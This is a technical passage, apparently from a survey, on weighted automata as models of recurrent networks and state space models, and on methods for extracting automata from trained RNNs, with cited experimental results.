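Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, designed a network of this kind to be easy to interpret. Each symbol x has its own matrix W(x) and its own bias vector b(x), and the update is

hₜ = W(xₜ)hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ).

Appending a constant 1 to the hidden state makes the update linear despite the added vector b(x). The matrix A(x) is W(x) with b(x) as an extra column and (0, …, 0, 1) as an extra row, and it maps (h, 1) to (W(x)h + b(x), 1). A network with k units is therefore a weighted automaton with k + 1 dimensions.

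The network predicts the next character of a text. A matrix R and a bias vector r turn the hidden state hₜ into a vector of logits, Rhₜ + r, with one logit for each possible character. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the sum.

On Text8, a dataset of Wikipedia text with 27 characters, the largest switched network reached 1.58 bits per character (lower is better), against 1.59 for an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control its memory) with the same number of parameters. At 80,000 parameters, the switched network did worse than the LSTM, with 1.92 bits against 1.85. On the larger Billion Word Benchmark, the best LSTM reached 1.1 bits with 44 million parameters, and the best switched network reached 1.36 with 41 million. Giving all characters the same matrix raised the loss on Text8 to 3.1 bits, however large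 the network, so most of the network's performance depends on switching matrices between characters.

Because the update has no non-linear function, the logits split into one contribution per input character:

logits = r + Σₛ R W(xₜ) … W(xₛ₊₁) b(xₛ),

where s runs from 0 to t and b(x₀) stands for the initial hidden state. Foerster and colleagues used this sum to explain single predictions. After "annual reve", the contributions from "reve" alone favour r, as in "reverse". Adding those from "annual" makes n the most likely character, as in "revenue". On average the contributions shrink quickly over the first ten or so characters and more slowly after that. Cutting off everything older than about ten characters hardly hurt the predictions.

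In the automaton's diagram, the appended 1 is an extra state with a loop of weight 1, like state p in the binary-number machine. Each path that starts there can cross once into the other states, and a character's contribution to the sum is the total weight of the paths that cross when the network reads that character.

These contributions are exact, but they depend on where the hidden space has its origin. For example, a one-unit network for parity can start at h = 0, leave h unchanged on a 0 and replace it with 1 − h on a 1. On the string 11, the first 1 contributes −1 and the second +1. The same network can be written in terms of g = 1 − 2h, which starts at 1 and changes sign on every 1. This version has no bias vector, so neither 1 contributes anything, and the whole prediction comes from the initial state and the output bias. Both versions give the same output on every string. The contribution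 assigned to "annual" therefore depends partly on the coordinates that training happened to produce.

Foerster and colleagues reverse-engineered one network completely. It had 35 units and tracked the nesting depth of two kinds of brackets, each from 0 to 5, in a string that also contained a noise character. It reported the depths with a delay of one step. In the original coordinates, the network's matrices show no obvious structure. After a change of basis, found by linear regression, every hidden state has four 1s and zeros everywhere else. Two of the 1s mark the current depths, and the other two mark the previous depths, which the network outputs. The matrix for an opening bracket raises the current depth of that kind of bracket by one, up to a maximum of 5, and leaves the current depth of the other kind unchanged.

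This solution uses 24 of the 35 dimensions, in four blocks of six. A deterministic automaton would need 36 states just for the combinations of current depths. The network is smaller because a vector can hold two marks at once, whereas a deterministic automaton is in one state at a time.

### Logits have the linear form, probabilities usually do not

Each logit of a switched network is the value of a weighted automaton, and these automata all share one set of matrices. The table of logits for all prefixes and suffixes therefore has low rank, which is the property that rank tests on large language models check. After the softmax, the table generally no longer has low rank.

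A small example shows how completely. Let the logit for the character 1 be the number n of 1s read so far, and the logit for 0 always be 0. Two dimensions suffice for both. The probability of a 1 is then 1/(1 + e⁻ⁿ). For a prefix of i 1s and a suffix of j 1s, the entry in the Hankel matrix is

1/(1 + e⁻ⁱe⁻ʲ) = eⁱ/(eⁱ + e⁻ʲ).

Apart from the factor eⁱ, which only rescales the rows, this is a Cauchy matrix, a table of the form 1/(aᵢ + bⱼ). Cauchy matrices with distinct positive a's and distinct positive b's are invertible, so the k × k table has rank k for every k. No finite weighted automaton computes these probabilities, although a two-dimensional one computes their logits.

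### The cost in parameters

A weighted automaton with k dimensions and an alphabet of |V| symbols has one k × k matrix per symbol plus the vectors α and β, for a total of |V|k² + 2k parameters. A simple recurrent network with k units and a single output has |V|k + k² + 2k parameters, because all symbols share one matrix and each adds only a vector. With two symbols and ten dimensions, the automaton has 220 parameters and the network has 140. With 50,000 symbols and 1,000 dimensions, the automaton has about 50 billion and the network about 51 million.

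The Text8 network that Foerster and colleagues analysed had 216 units and 1,271,619 parameters, 1,259,712 of them in the 27 matrices. An Elman network with the same number of parameters could have about 1,100 units. When Foerster and colleagues used pairs of characters as symbols, which raised the number of matrices to 729, the LSTM did better at equal size, with 3.4 bits per pair against 3.55. But each step uses only one matrix, and one can multiply the matrices for a frequent word in advance and then process the word in a single step.

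### From rational recurrences to state space models

Current models avoid the cost by computing each matrix from a vector that represents the token (a word or piece of a word), and by restricting the matrix to a simple shape. The simplest shape is diagonal, where every coordinate of the memory has its own update:

cₜ = r(xₜ)cₜ₋₁ + u(xₜ).

Here r(x) sets how much of the old value to keep, and u(x) is the amount to add. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, point out that this is the memory update of an LSTM whose gates depend only on the input. They list the Quasi-RNN, the Simple Recurrent Unit and Mamba (a widely used state space model) as forms of it.

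Appending the constant 1 makes each coordinate a two-state weighted automaton. It has the same diagram as the binary-number machine, with weight u(x) on the transition to the second state and r(x) on that state's loop. In 2018 Hao Peng and colleagues coined the term "rational recurrences" for updates that a finite set of weighted automata can compute this way.

Other layers keep a matrix M as their memory. Mamba-2 multiplies it by a number λ and adds a product of two vectors, M ← λM + vkᵀ, where λ, v and k come from the token. DeltaNet first removes what the memory already stores under k: M ← M + η(v − Mk)kᵀ. Both updates are linear in M, so writing the entries of M as one long vector again gives a weighted automaton. The output is Mq, where the vector q also depends on the token. For a given token, Mq is a linear function of the previous memory, so it can be included in the state vector.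 Irie and Gershman also show that attention without its softmax has the update M ← M + vkᵀ, so a single such layer applied directly to tokens is also a weighted automaton.

All this requires the matrix to depend only on the current token. In some models the gates also use earlier tokens, for example the previous three. An exact automaton still exists, but its state must also encode those earlier tokens, which can multiply its number of dimensions by the cube of the vocabulary size.

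### What the shape of the matrix allows

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, asked why such layers failed at parity, which a one-dimensional automaton computes by multiplying its state by −1 at each 1. The diagonal entries of Mamba's transition matrix lay between 0 and 1. When such a layer reads a long run of 1s, each coordinate of its state moves steadily towards a limit or grows without bound. With finite precision, the state eventually stops changing in any useful way, while the correct answer keeps alternating between odd and even.

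They proved that a linear recurrent network with finite precision, any finite number of layers and matrices of any shape can compute parity for all lengths only if some matrix in some layer has an eigenvalue that is not a non-negative real number. A matrix can meet this condition without having negative or complex entries. The swap matrix, for example, contains only zeros and ones but has the eigenvalue −1. The eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries, so it needs a negative or complex entry to meet the condition.

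The fix requires no extra computation. Grazzi and colleagues replaced each diagonal entry s of Mamba with 2s − 1, which stretches the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. In DeltaNet, they replaced the matrix I − ηkkᵀ with I − 2ηkkᵀ, which is the swap matrix when η = 1 and k = (1, −1)/√2. They trained the models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256, scaling the scores so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1. On parity, the best score from three runs rose from 0.000 to 1.000 for Mamba and from 0.017 to 1.000 for DeltaNet.

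Counting modulo 3 is harder because the memory must return to its starting point after three steps rather than two. A real diagonal matrix can keep a coordinate or flip its sign, but neither operation has a period of three. A rotation by 120 degrees does, and its eigenvalues are complex. Grazzi and colleagues proved that counting modulo any number that is not a power of two requires a matrix, or a product of matrices, with complex eigenvalues. DeltaNet can produce a rotation by combining steps, because two reflections make a rotation.

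Diagonal matrices also commute with one another. Terzić, Menet and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models*, note that a change of basis can make all of a layer's matrices diagonal only if they commute. With the added vector u(x), such a layer can still be sensitive to order, as the binary-number machine shows. With complex entries and enough stacked layers, diagonal models can imitate every automaton whose reversible part is "solvable", meaning it can be built from commuting pieces. The rearrangements of five objects are not solvable, and William Merrill and colleagues showed that diagonal models with a fixed number of layers can't track them, assuming a standard conjecture about circuits.

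A dense matrix has none of these limits. One layer with N dimensions can imitate any deterministic automaton with N states, but multiplying two dense matrices takes on the order of N³ operations. Terzić and colleagues avoid this with matrices of the form PD, where D is diagonal and every column of P contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Products of such matrices keep the form and take only on the order of N operations. The transition matrices of a deterministic automaton have the same form as P, since each state has one successor for each symbol, so a layer of this type is a deterministic automaton with weighted transitions.

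*Flash PD-SSM* (Carzaniga, Menet and colleagues, 2026) made the idea practical for larger models. The original layer was more than forty times slower than Mamba-2 because it blended a new dense matrix for every token before choosing the 1s. The new version picks one matrix from a trained list, much as a switched network does, and trains at close to DeltaNet's speed in models of up to 3 billion parameters. The table gives the paper's results for two-layer models on strings longer than those in training, as mean accuracy in per cent over five runs. In the cycle task, the model follows steps around a ring of five positions.

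| Matrix | Model | Parity | Cycle | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagonal | Mamba-2 | 54.2 | 48.4 | 33.1 |
| Complex diagonal | Mamba-3 | 76.5 | 69.0 | 46.8 |
| Identity minus kkᵀ term | DeltaNet, range [0, 1] | 57.8 | 49.8 | 42.2 |
| Identity minus kkᵀ term | DeltaNet, range [−1, 1] | 97.7 | 46.7 | 66.4 |
| One entry per column | PD-SSM | 99.9 | 99.5 | 96.2 |
| One entry per column | Flash PD-SSM | 99.0 | 92.7 | 94.7 |
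| (guessing) | | 50.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The scores broadly follow the theory, except for Mamba-3's score on the cycle task. Mamba-3 has complex entries, and a single complex number that rotates by a fifth of a turn solves the task, but the model reached only 69.0%. Training can fail to find the right automaton even when the network can represent it.

Fishell and colleagues found the same gap with machines from SYNTCOMP, a benchmark of control programs. Classic state space models, trained from random weights, reproduced 33.3% of the machines perfectly, compared with 77.3% for the automata-learning algorithm L*, which can query the target machine. The models probably fell short partly because they used one fixed matrix and added the input. The argument about parity shows that such models cannot represent many automata with a linear readout. Fishell and colleagues then initialised models with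 the exact matrices of a Moore machine, plus a little noise, and trained them on a related task that also required unlimited counting. These models reached 90% accuracy an average of 243 epochs earlier than randomly initialised ones.

### Why a stack of layers is different

The first layer of a state space model receives tokens, but the second receives the first layer's outputs, which depend on the whole prefix. Whether the stack is still a weighted automaton depends on how the second layer uses those outputs.

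If the second layer only applies a linear map to the first layer's outputs and adds the result to its memory, the two layers together are equivalent to a single weighted automaton. Mohri proves this by joining the two memories into one vector. The matrix that updates this vector has the two layers' matrices on its diagonal and the connecting map in an off-diagonal block, so the automaton's dimension is the sum of the two layers' dimensions.

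In practice, the first layer's outputs pass through non-linear functions and also determine the second layer's matrix. Mohri argues that a single automaton then needs about d₁ × d₂ dimensions to imitate layers of d₁ and d₂ dimensions. Sometimes no finite number of dimensions is enough. For example, if the first layer counts the symbols and the second multiplies its memory by that count at each step, the second layer's memory holds 1 · 2 · … · n = n! after n symbols. A weighted automaton's values grow at most exponentially with the length of the string, and n! grows faster, so no weighted automaton can imitate this stack, even though both layers have linear updates.

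### A weighted automaton beside a transformer

Mohri's Rational Transductors keep the exact correspondence by feeding the automaton only tokens. The automaton runs alongside a transformer, and before every transformer layer, the model adds a linear map of the automaton's current state vector to the transformer's own vector at that position. The transformer can be non-linear without breaking the correspondence because it passes nothing back to the automaton. Ordinary transformers already contain a simple case, since the sine and cosine values that mark a token's position are the state vector of an automaton that applies the same rotation for every symbol.

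Mohri tested the design on synthetic tasks:

- Counting 1s modulo 5: after training on strings of length 40, a model with an eight-dimensional automaton stayed above 99% accuracy up to length 1,000. A standard transformer fell to about 20%, the level of guessing.
- Adding two long numbers: after training on 10 to 40 digits, a model with a four-dimensional automaton got every digit right on all test sums of up to 1,000 digits. The transformer got none of the 100-digit sums entirely right.
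- Computing the value of a 64-digit binary string, scaled to lie between 0 and 1: the mean squared error was 5.9 × 10⁻⁹, against 8.4 × 10⁻² for a transformer and an LSTM, which is no better than always guessing the average.

On the last task, the binary-number function, the model's typical error is about 0.00008, so it gets roughly the first thirteen binary digits right. Mohri matched the type of matrix to each task, using orthogonal matrices for counting, column-stochastic ones for addition and unrestricted ones for binary numbers. The transformer in the first two tasks had a position code with untrained entries beyond the training length, so it was likely to fail on longer inputs. The experiments include no state space models or natural language.

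### What a non-linear update adds

An LSTM's memory cell follows the same equation as the diagonal layers above, cₜ = rₜcₜ₋₁ + uₜ, but its gates also depend on its previous output. If r is fixed at 1 and u is +1 for one symbol and −1 for another, the cell is a counter. A weighted automaton can also implement this counter, but it can't let the current count change the effect of the next symbol.

A single hidden unit shows the difference. Let h start at 0, go up by one on the symbol u and down by one on the symbol d, but never below 0. This is an Elman network with max(0, ·) in place of the hyperbolic tangent, and by the formula above it has five parameters. After a prefix of i u's and a suffix of j d's followed by j u's, h is max(i, j). In the table of these values, with a row for each i and a column for each j, subtracting row i from row i + 1 gives i + 1 ones followed by zeros, so the first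 k rows have rank k. The Hankel matrix contains this table and therefore has infinite rank, so no finite weighted automaton computes h.

Non-linear functions can also correct small errors in stored values. If a value drifts slightly from −1 or +1, the hyperbolic tangent can push it back, whereas an orthogonal matrix preserves every error. In Mohri's counting experiment, rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic became visible after about 1,000 multiplications, and 64-bit arithmetic removed them.

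The effect of a symbol on an LSTM depends on the current hidden state, so a string does not act on the memory as one fixed matrix. This means that transition matrices can't be read off the weights, and an analyst who wants an automaton has to construct one from the network's behaviour.

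## Extracting a weighted automaton from a trained network

Extraction means building an automaton that imitates a trained network. Researchers developed most of the methods between 2018 and 2023, for LSTMs and for GRUs, a simpler kind of gated recurrent network. One method fills a Hankel table with the network's outputs and factorises it. Another starts with a small automaton and corrects it wherever its output differs from the network's. For text, where the alphabet is a whole vocabulary, the usual method is to cluster the network's activations and count the transitions between clusters.

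### Spectral extraction from queries alone

With a trained network, an analyst need not estimate the Hankel table from a sample, because the network returns an exact value for any string. Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, extracted automata this way without using the hidden states or the training data. The analyst supplies the network, the size of the table and a rank r. The method then has three steps:

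1. Draw random strings, with every symbol equally likely. Add all prefixes of each string to the set of prefixes and all its suffixes to the set of suffixes, until both sets are large enough.
2. Fill the tables H and H(σ) with the network's outputs.
3. Finish with the usual spectral algorithm, keeping the r largest singular values.

The networks were GRUs that predict the next symbol. A string's probability is the product of the probabilities the network predicts for each of its symbols and for the end marker. Forty-eight data sets came from PAutomaC, a competition in which entrants learned artificial probabilistic machines from samples. These machines had 6 to 73 states and 4 to 23 symbols. Of the two real data sets, one contained English verbs spelled letter by letter, and the other contained fuel-consumption readings from trucks, coded as 18 symbols.

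One measure of quality was the network's perplexity divided by the automaton's. A ratio of 1 means the automaton predicts whole strings as well as the network does. On the competition's test strings, the ratio was between 0.99 and 1.01 for 37 of the 47 problems in the published tables. The worst ratios were 0.37 on problem 9, where the automaton's perplexity was 2.7 times the network's, and 0.75 on problem 18.

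Another measure, NDCG, scores individual predictions. It adds up the network's probabilities for the automaton's top five next symbols, gives more weight to the higher-ranked ones, and divides by the largest possible total. NDCG was above 0.9 for 28 of the 47 problems and below 0.8 for 12, with a minimum of 0.44.

The two measures can differ sharply. On problem 34 the perplexity ratio was 0.999 but the NDCG was only 0.57. Perplexity weights each string by its probability, so rare strings hardly affect it, whereas NDCG weights every prefix in the test set equally. The automata also gave some strings negative values (41% of the test strings on problem 34), which Ayache and colleagues replaced with 10⁻³⁰ before computing the perplexity. They argue that a negative value amounts to a probability of zero, which is nearly right for a very unlikely string. But in all twelve problems with an NDCG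 below 0.8, the automaton with the best perplexity gave negative values to at least 23% of the test strings. A good perplexity ratio is therefore weak evidence that the automaton predicts like the network in unusual contexts.

These are also best-case figures. Ayache and colleagues tried ranks from 1 to 100 and several table sizes, and reported the best result for each measure on the same strings they used to choose the settings.

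The automata with the best perplexity had between 2 and 100 dimensions. Some small ones did very well. For problem 24, an automaton with five dimensions scored 0.998 on both measures, and for problem 37, one with eleven dimensions matched the network's perplexity, although the machine that generated the data had 69 states. The largest automata can't be read as diagrams, because one with 100 dimensions and 20 symbols has 200,200 weights. Ayache and colleagues suggest choosing a low rank when readability matters more than accuracy.

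The choice of strings is again the weak point, because uniformly random strings can miss those that reveal the network's memory. On the English verbs, doubling the table from 400 to 800 prefixes and suffixes clearly improved the NDCG. Eyraud and Ayache (2021) later extended the experiments to 62 data sets in *Distillation of weighted automata from recurrent neural networks using a spectral approach*, and again judged the automata good approximations.

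### The best automaton of a given size

Dropping small singular values gives a smaller automaton, but not necessarily the best one of its size. Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau (2021) looked for the best one in *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling*. They measured the distance between a network and an automaton by the spectral norm (the largest singular value) of the difference between their infinite Hankel matrices.

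For ordinary matrices, keeping the k largest singular values gives the closest matrix of rank k, and the error equals the first singular value left out. This has been known since 1936. But the truncated matrix is usually no longer a Hankel matrix, and an example from Lacroce and colleagues shows why. The alphabet has the single letter a, and a string of n a's has probability (8/9) · 3⁻ⁿ if n is even and 0 if n is odd. The Hankel matrix has rank 2, with singular values 0.9 and 0.1. Dropping the smaller one sets to zero every entry whose prefix and suffix both have odd length, and leaves the rest unchanged. The string aa then has the value 8/81 when split into the empty string and aa, but 0 when split into a and a, and no automaton can return both values for the same string.

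For alphabets of one letter, a theorem that Adamyan, Arov and Krein published in 1971 removes the difficulty by showing that some Hankel matrix of rank k has the same minimal error. In the example, the best one-state automaton gives the empty string the value 0.9 and every other string the value 0, and its error is exactly 0.1. This automaton is the best in the spectral norm even though it gives probability 0 to aa, whose true probability is almost 0.1. It would be useless by perplexity, so which automaton is best depends heavily on the error measure.

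A network's Hankel matrix may have infinite rank, and an analyst can only query finitely many strings. Lacroce and colleagues query all strings up to some length n, treat longer ones as having probability zero, and compute the best k-state automaton for this shortened table. If s is the first singular value left out of the network's true matrix and m is the total probability of the strings longer than n, then

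s ≤ error ≤ s + 2m.

Longer queries reduce m, and the automaton approaches the best possible one. The spectral norm of the error also bounds the error on any single string. An analyst can instead set a tolerance for this norm and look for the smallest automaton within it. In the ideal case, the number of states equals the number of singular values above the tolerance.

The guarantee covers only one-letter alphabets. A string over one letter is determined by its length, and the proof uses Fourier series to turn functions of the length into functions on the unit circle. This step fails with two or more letters because the order of symbols matters. A language model over one letter can only predict when a string will end, so the result does not apply to any of the networks that Ayache and colleagues studied. *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case*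 (2022) addresses larger alphabets.

### Learning from counterexamples

Dana Angluin's algorithm L*, published in 1987, chooses which strings to query as it runs. It learns a deterministic automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query returns the target's output on one string. An equivalence query either confirms that a proposed automaton is correct or returns a counterexample, a string on which the automaton is wrong. The algorithm fills a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix, and treats prefixes with equal rows as the same state. When the row for every one-symbol extension of a prefix in the table matches an existing row, the algorithm proposes an automaton. If it receives a counterexample, it adds new rows and repeats the process.

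A network trained on language rarely produces two equal rows, because its hidden states are vectors of real numbers. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) therefore introduced a tolerance t and counts two rows as matching if no entry differs by more than t. Each entry is the probability of a string's last symbol given the symbols before it. Probabilities of whole strings would not work, because long strings all have probabilities near zero and would all match.

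The output is a deterministic probabilistic automaton. It is in one state at a time, and each state has a probability for every next symbol. The current state and the symbol together determine the next state. The automaton runs by table lookup and, unlike many spectral automata, always returns valid probabilities.

Matching within a tolerance is not transitive. With t = 0.1, a probability of 0.38 matches both 0.30 and 0.46, but those two do not match each other. Weiss and colleagues first group rows that roughly match, then split any group whose members lead to different groups on the same symbol. They split the groups again until all members of each group match each other, and then repeat the first kind of split. Each state's probabilities are averages over its prefixes, weighted toward likelier prefixes.

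No procedure can answer equivalence queries for networks in general, so Weiss and colleagues sample strings from both the network and the automaton and compare the two models' predictions after every prefix. They accept the automaton if no prediction differs by more than a tolerance t.

This can go wrong even with a simple source. Suppose the source picks one of two coins at random, with probabilities of heads of 0.9 and 0.1, and then keeps tossing that coin. A weighted automaton with two states, one for each coin, computes the probability of every sequence. The chance that the next toss is heads depends on the lead of heads over tails so far: 0.5 for a lead of zero, 0.82 for one, 0.89 for two, and so on towards 0.9. An exact deterministic automaton needs a separate state for every lead, so it needs infinitely many.

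With t = 0.1, leads of one and two match, so the first proposed automaton has only three states: "level", "heads ahead" and "tails ahead". After heads, heads, tails, it returns to "level" and predicts 0.5, where the right answer is 0.82. After this counterexample, the automaton has to distinguish leads of one and two. The next shortest counterexample, three heads then two tails, is about eleven times rarer, and each later one is rarer again. The automaton keeps growing until the sample happens to contain no counterexample. Weiss and colleagues let the user stop at any time and build an automaton from the unfinished table.

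The tolerance also applies only to one prediction at a time. If the network gives each symbol in a twenty-symbol string a probability of 0.5 and the automaton gives each 0.4, every prediction is within the tolerance, but the probabilities of the whole string differ by a factor of about 87.

In experiments by Weiss and colleagues, the deterministic automata often predicted the next symbol better than spectral automata extracted from the same networks, measured by both the error rate of the top prediction and NDCG. Weiss and colleagues also argue that deterministic machines resemble recurrent networks more closely, because other weighted automata are non-deterministic. This argument applies to the automata's diagrams but, as Mohri points out, not to their linear form.

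### What the queries leave open

Both spectral extraction and the method of Weiss and colleagues use only the network's outputs. Two networks with the same outputs on the queried strings therefore give identical tables and the same extracted automaton, however differently they work inside. For example, one network might compute parity by storing a single number and flipping its sign at every 1, while another might spread the same information over fifty units and update them through hyperbolic tangents.

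A successful extraction by queries shows that the network and the automaton agree on the strings tested. The automaton can then be used to predict the network's output on similar strings, or to replace the network where speed matters. Their agreement is not evidence that the network's hidden state contains the automaton's state vector in any simple form, or that the network updates that vector the way the automaton does.

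### A regression from hidden states to state vectors

*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2020) uses the network's hidden states to guide the search for counterexamples. It extracts general weighted automata with Balle and Mohri's version of L*, in which a new row only has to be a linear combination of existing rows, up to a tolerance for noise, rather than equal to one of them.

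For each proposed automaton, the search has two vectors for every string w it has tried: the network's hidden state h(w) and the automaton's state vector v(w). Regression, the fitting of a function to examples, then gives a function p with

p(h(w)) ≈ v(w)

for as many of these strings as possible. Okudono and colleagues used Gaussian process regression, which can fit strongly curved functions. The function p translates the network's memory into the automaton's coordinates, where the search can judge whether two strings leave the network in similar conditions. Starting from the empty string, it repeats these steps:

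1. Take the most promising string w from a waiting list. If the outputs of network and automaton differ by 0.05 or more, return w as a counterexample.
2. Look for an earlier string that p places close to w and for which p gives the wrong state vector. If there is one, fit p again with w included.
3. Count the earlier strings that p places close to w. If there are more than M of them, this region is well explored and the search does not continue from w. Otherwise, add w followed by each possible symbol to the list. These extensions get a high priority if p places w far from every earlier string.

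The search accepts the automaton if the list becomes empty. The list may never become empty, because p can keep placing strings in unexplored regions. Okudono and colleagues therefore also accept the automaton once the most promising string is longer than any in the training data.

"Close" has an exact meaning here. For an automaton with k dimensions and an error tolerance e, two vectors x and y are close if

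Σ βᵢ²(xᵢ − yᵢ)² < e²/k.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the automaton's outputs for two close vectors then differ by less than e. However, the rule accounts only for the current output. If βᵢ is 0, coordinate i does not affect closeness, even if it determines the automaton's output after the next symbol. Closeness also depends on the basis, as does any distance between state vectors.

To test accuracy, Okudono and colleagues trained two-layer LSTMs to imitate random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states, 4 to 15 symbols and outputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They compared the regression method with a plain search that tries strings in order of length. With M = 5, the regression method had a mean squared error of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, a typical error of about 0.02, and took 6,394 seconds on average. The plain search had a mean squared error of 15.9 × 10⁻⁴ after 1,778 seconds with its smallest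 search limit, and 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ after 6,549 seconds with its largest. The regression method was therefore no more accurate than the plain search when both ran for about the same time. With the largest alphabet, most runs came close to the limit of 10,000 seconds.

The results were similar when the training strings excluded certain patterns, as real data do. In this case, the regression method with M = 2 had the lowest average error, but its lead came from the largest of the eight configurations. Over the other seven, the longest plain search was just as accurate.

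The extracted automata were larger than the originals. For networks trained on 20-state automata with 15 symbols, they had 38 states on average. They were also about 1,300 times faster than the LSTMs, taking 0.023 milliseconds per string on an ordinary processor, while the LSTMs took 30 milliseconds on a graphics card.

These networks had learned functions that a weighted automaton can compute. In another experiment the LSTM learned a function that no finite weighted automaton can compute. Its value is 1 − (1/2)ᴺ for a string with balanced brackets nested N deep, and 0 for an unbalanced string. Digits can appear anywhere in the string and don't affect the value. With M = 5 the search returned a three-state automaton that handles only depth one. Its published weights give 0.499 at depth one, close to the correct 1/2, but practically 0 for (()) instead of 3/4. With M = 15 the search returned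 a six-state automaton that handles nesting up to depth two. Both automata correctly ignored digits, since the matrices for all ten were close to the identity.

The rule for closeness may explain part of this. In the three-state automaton, the coordinate that records an open bracket has a final weight of 0, since an unbalanced string has the value 0. The search therefore can't distinguish one open bracket from two, and it may stop exploring before it reaches a more deeply nested string.

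We can infer little about the network from the existence of p, which maps hidden states directly to the automaton's state vectors. Suppose that the network and a minimal automaton agree on every string. The hidden state after a prefix determines the network's output after every continuation, and Kiefer's construction shows that a list of such outputs is the automaton's state vector in some basis. Such a function must therefore exist, whatever happens inside the network. A match is informative only if p has to be simple, for example linear. Okudono and colleagues did not restrict p in this way and used it only to guide the search.

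### Clustering for natural language

Table-filling methods become too slow when the alphabet is a vocabulary of thousands of words. The alternative is to run the network on real text and summarise what it does. Omlin and Giles found in 1996 that the hidden states of networks trained on simple formal languages tend to cluster, and each cluster can serve as a state of an automaton.

In *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) cluster the network's outputs instead. Their LSTMs classify sentences and give a probability for each class after every word. The k-means algorithm groups these lists of probabilities around k centres, and each cluster becomes a state. For each word, they count how often it moves the network from one cluster to another, then divide each count by the total for its starting cluster to get the word's transition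 matrix. The final weights of a state are the class probabilities at the centre of its cluster.

Most words are too rare for their transitions to be estimated reliably from the data. In a data set of news headlines with 20,317 different words and 205,927 words in total, Wei and colleagues estimate that half the different words occur no more than about twice. With 40 clusters, nearly all of a rare word's transitions are unknown. If the missing entries stay at zero, a single rare word can turn the whole state vector to zero. Spreading the weight evenly over all clusters avoids this but discards what is known about the word.

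They estimate the missing transitions from those of similar clusters. Suppose that a word has never occurred in cluster 3. From cluster 1 it led once to cluster 1 and three times to cluster 2, and from cluster 2 it led once to each. If cluster 1 is similar enough to cluster 3 for its counts to be doubled, the combined counts are 3 transitions to cluster 1 and 7 to cluster 2, or 30% and 70%. Because many words don't move the network to another cluster, the method also assumes that the network stays in its current cluster with some probability, here one half. The estimated probabilities from cluster 3 are then 15% for moving to cluster 1, 35% for moving to cluster 2 and 50% for staying.

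Clustering also loses context, because a cluster records only the current class probabilities. To preserve some of it, Wei and colleagues replace every matrix A(σ) with cI + (1 − c)A(σ), where I is the identity and c is 0.2 or 0.4. At each word, the automaton then stays in its current state with probability c and otherwise follows A(σ), so the influence of earlier words fades gradually. They also create more sentences by replacing some words with near-synonyms and others with a marker for unknown words, and record the network's behaviour on these too.

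They tested the automata on the headlines, which fall into seven topics, and on Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. Agreement is the share of test sentences for which the automaton and the network choose the same class. Divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their class probabilities, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical.

| Treatment of the matrices | Headlines: agreement | Headlines: divergence | Comments: agreement | Comments: divergence |
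|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing entries zero | 26% | 0.25 | 57% | 0.09 |
| Missing entries uniform | 60% | 0.21 | 86% | 0.06 |
| Borrowed from similar clusters | 80% | 0.10 | 91% | 0.02 |
| … plus extra probability of staying | 82% | 0.13 | 92% | 0.03 |
| … plus additional sentences | 84% | 0.12 | 94% | 0.02 |

Filling the gaps accounts for most of the improvement. The extra probability of staying raises agreement slightly but makes the class probabilities less accurate. This extra probability is the same for every word, so it can't reproduce an LSTM's selective memory, which may keep one word for a long time and drop the next. The complete procedure took 85 seconds for the headlines and 315 seconds for the comments, far less time than the L* searches of Okudono and colleagues took on alphabets of 15 symbols.

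The deeper limitation is that the clusters use only the current output, which is the empty-suffix column of the Hankel table. Two prefixes can have the same current output and still lead to different outputs after the next word, as "not" and "very" might at the start of a comment. The automaton then puts them in the same state and can't recover the difference. Adding clusters does not solve this, and it leaves more gaps to fill. Without the borrowing method, agreement fell as the number of clusters rose from 10 to 50.

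With 40 states and 20,317 words, the matrices for the headlines contain about 32.5 million entries, so Wei and colleagues summarise them by computing how much each word shifts the class probabilities on average. The top words include "players" and "basketball" for sport, and "disease" and "cancer" for health.

They also used the matrices to predict the network's mistakes. "Exercise" and "sports" have similar meanings but very different matrices. The network classified the headline "exercise helps her age swimmingly" as health with 98.9% probability. When "sports" replaced "exercise", it classified the headline as sport with 92.7% probability. Across the headlines, when they used the matrices to help choose a replacement for one influential word, the network's answer changed to a wrong one in 34% of cases, compared with 17% when they used only a standard measure of word similarity. This is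 better evidence than agreement on the test set because the automaton predicted how the network would respond to a change in its input, but it still concerns only the network's outputs.

### Combining clusters with spectral learning

In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning* (October 2025), Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud proposed using clusters of hidden states to choose better strings for spectral extraction. They had not yet implemented or tested the method. It maintains two models of the network, a weighted automaton built from the current Hankel table and a coarse automaton whose states are regions of the hidden space. The coarse automaton starts with a single region.

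When the two models disagree on a test string, the network's output determines which one to repair. If the weighted automaton is wrong, the method adds the string's prefixes and suffixes to the Hankel table. If the coarse automaton is wrong, the method divides that automaton's regions further. The table would then grow only where the network's behaviour requires it, unlike the fixed random tables of Ayache and colleagues. As written, however, the procedure does nothing when both models make the same mistake, so it can miss a counterexample even among the strings it tests.

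## Comparing hidden states with automaton states on small tasks

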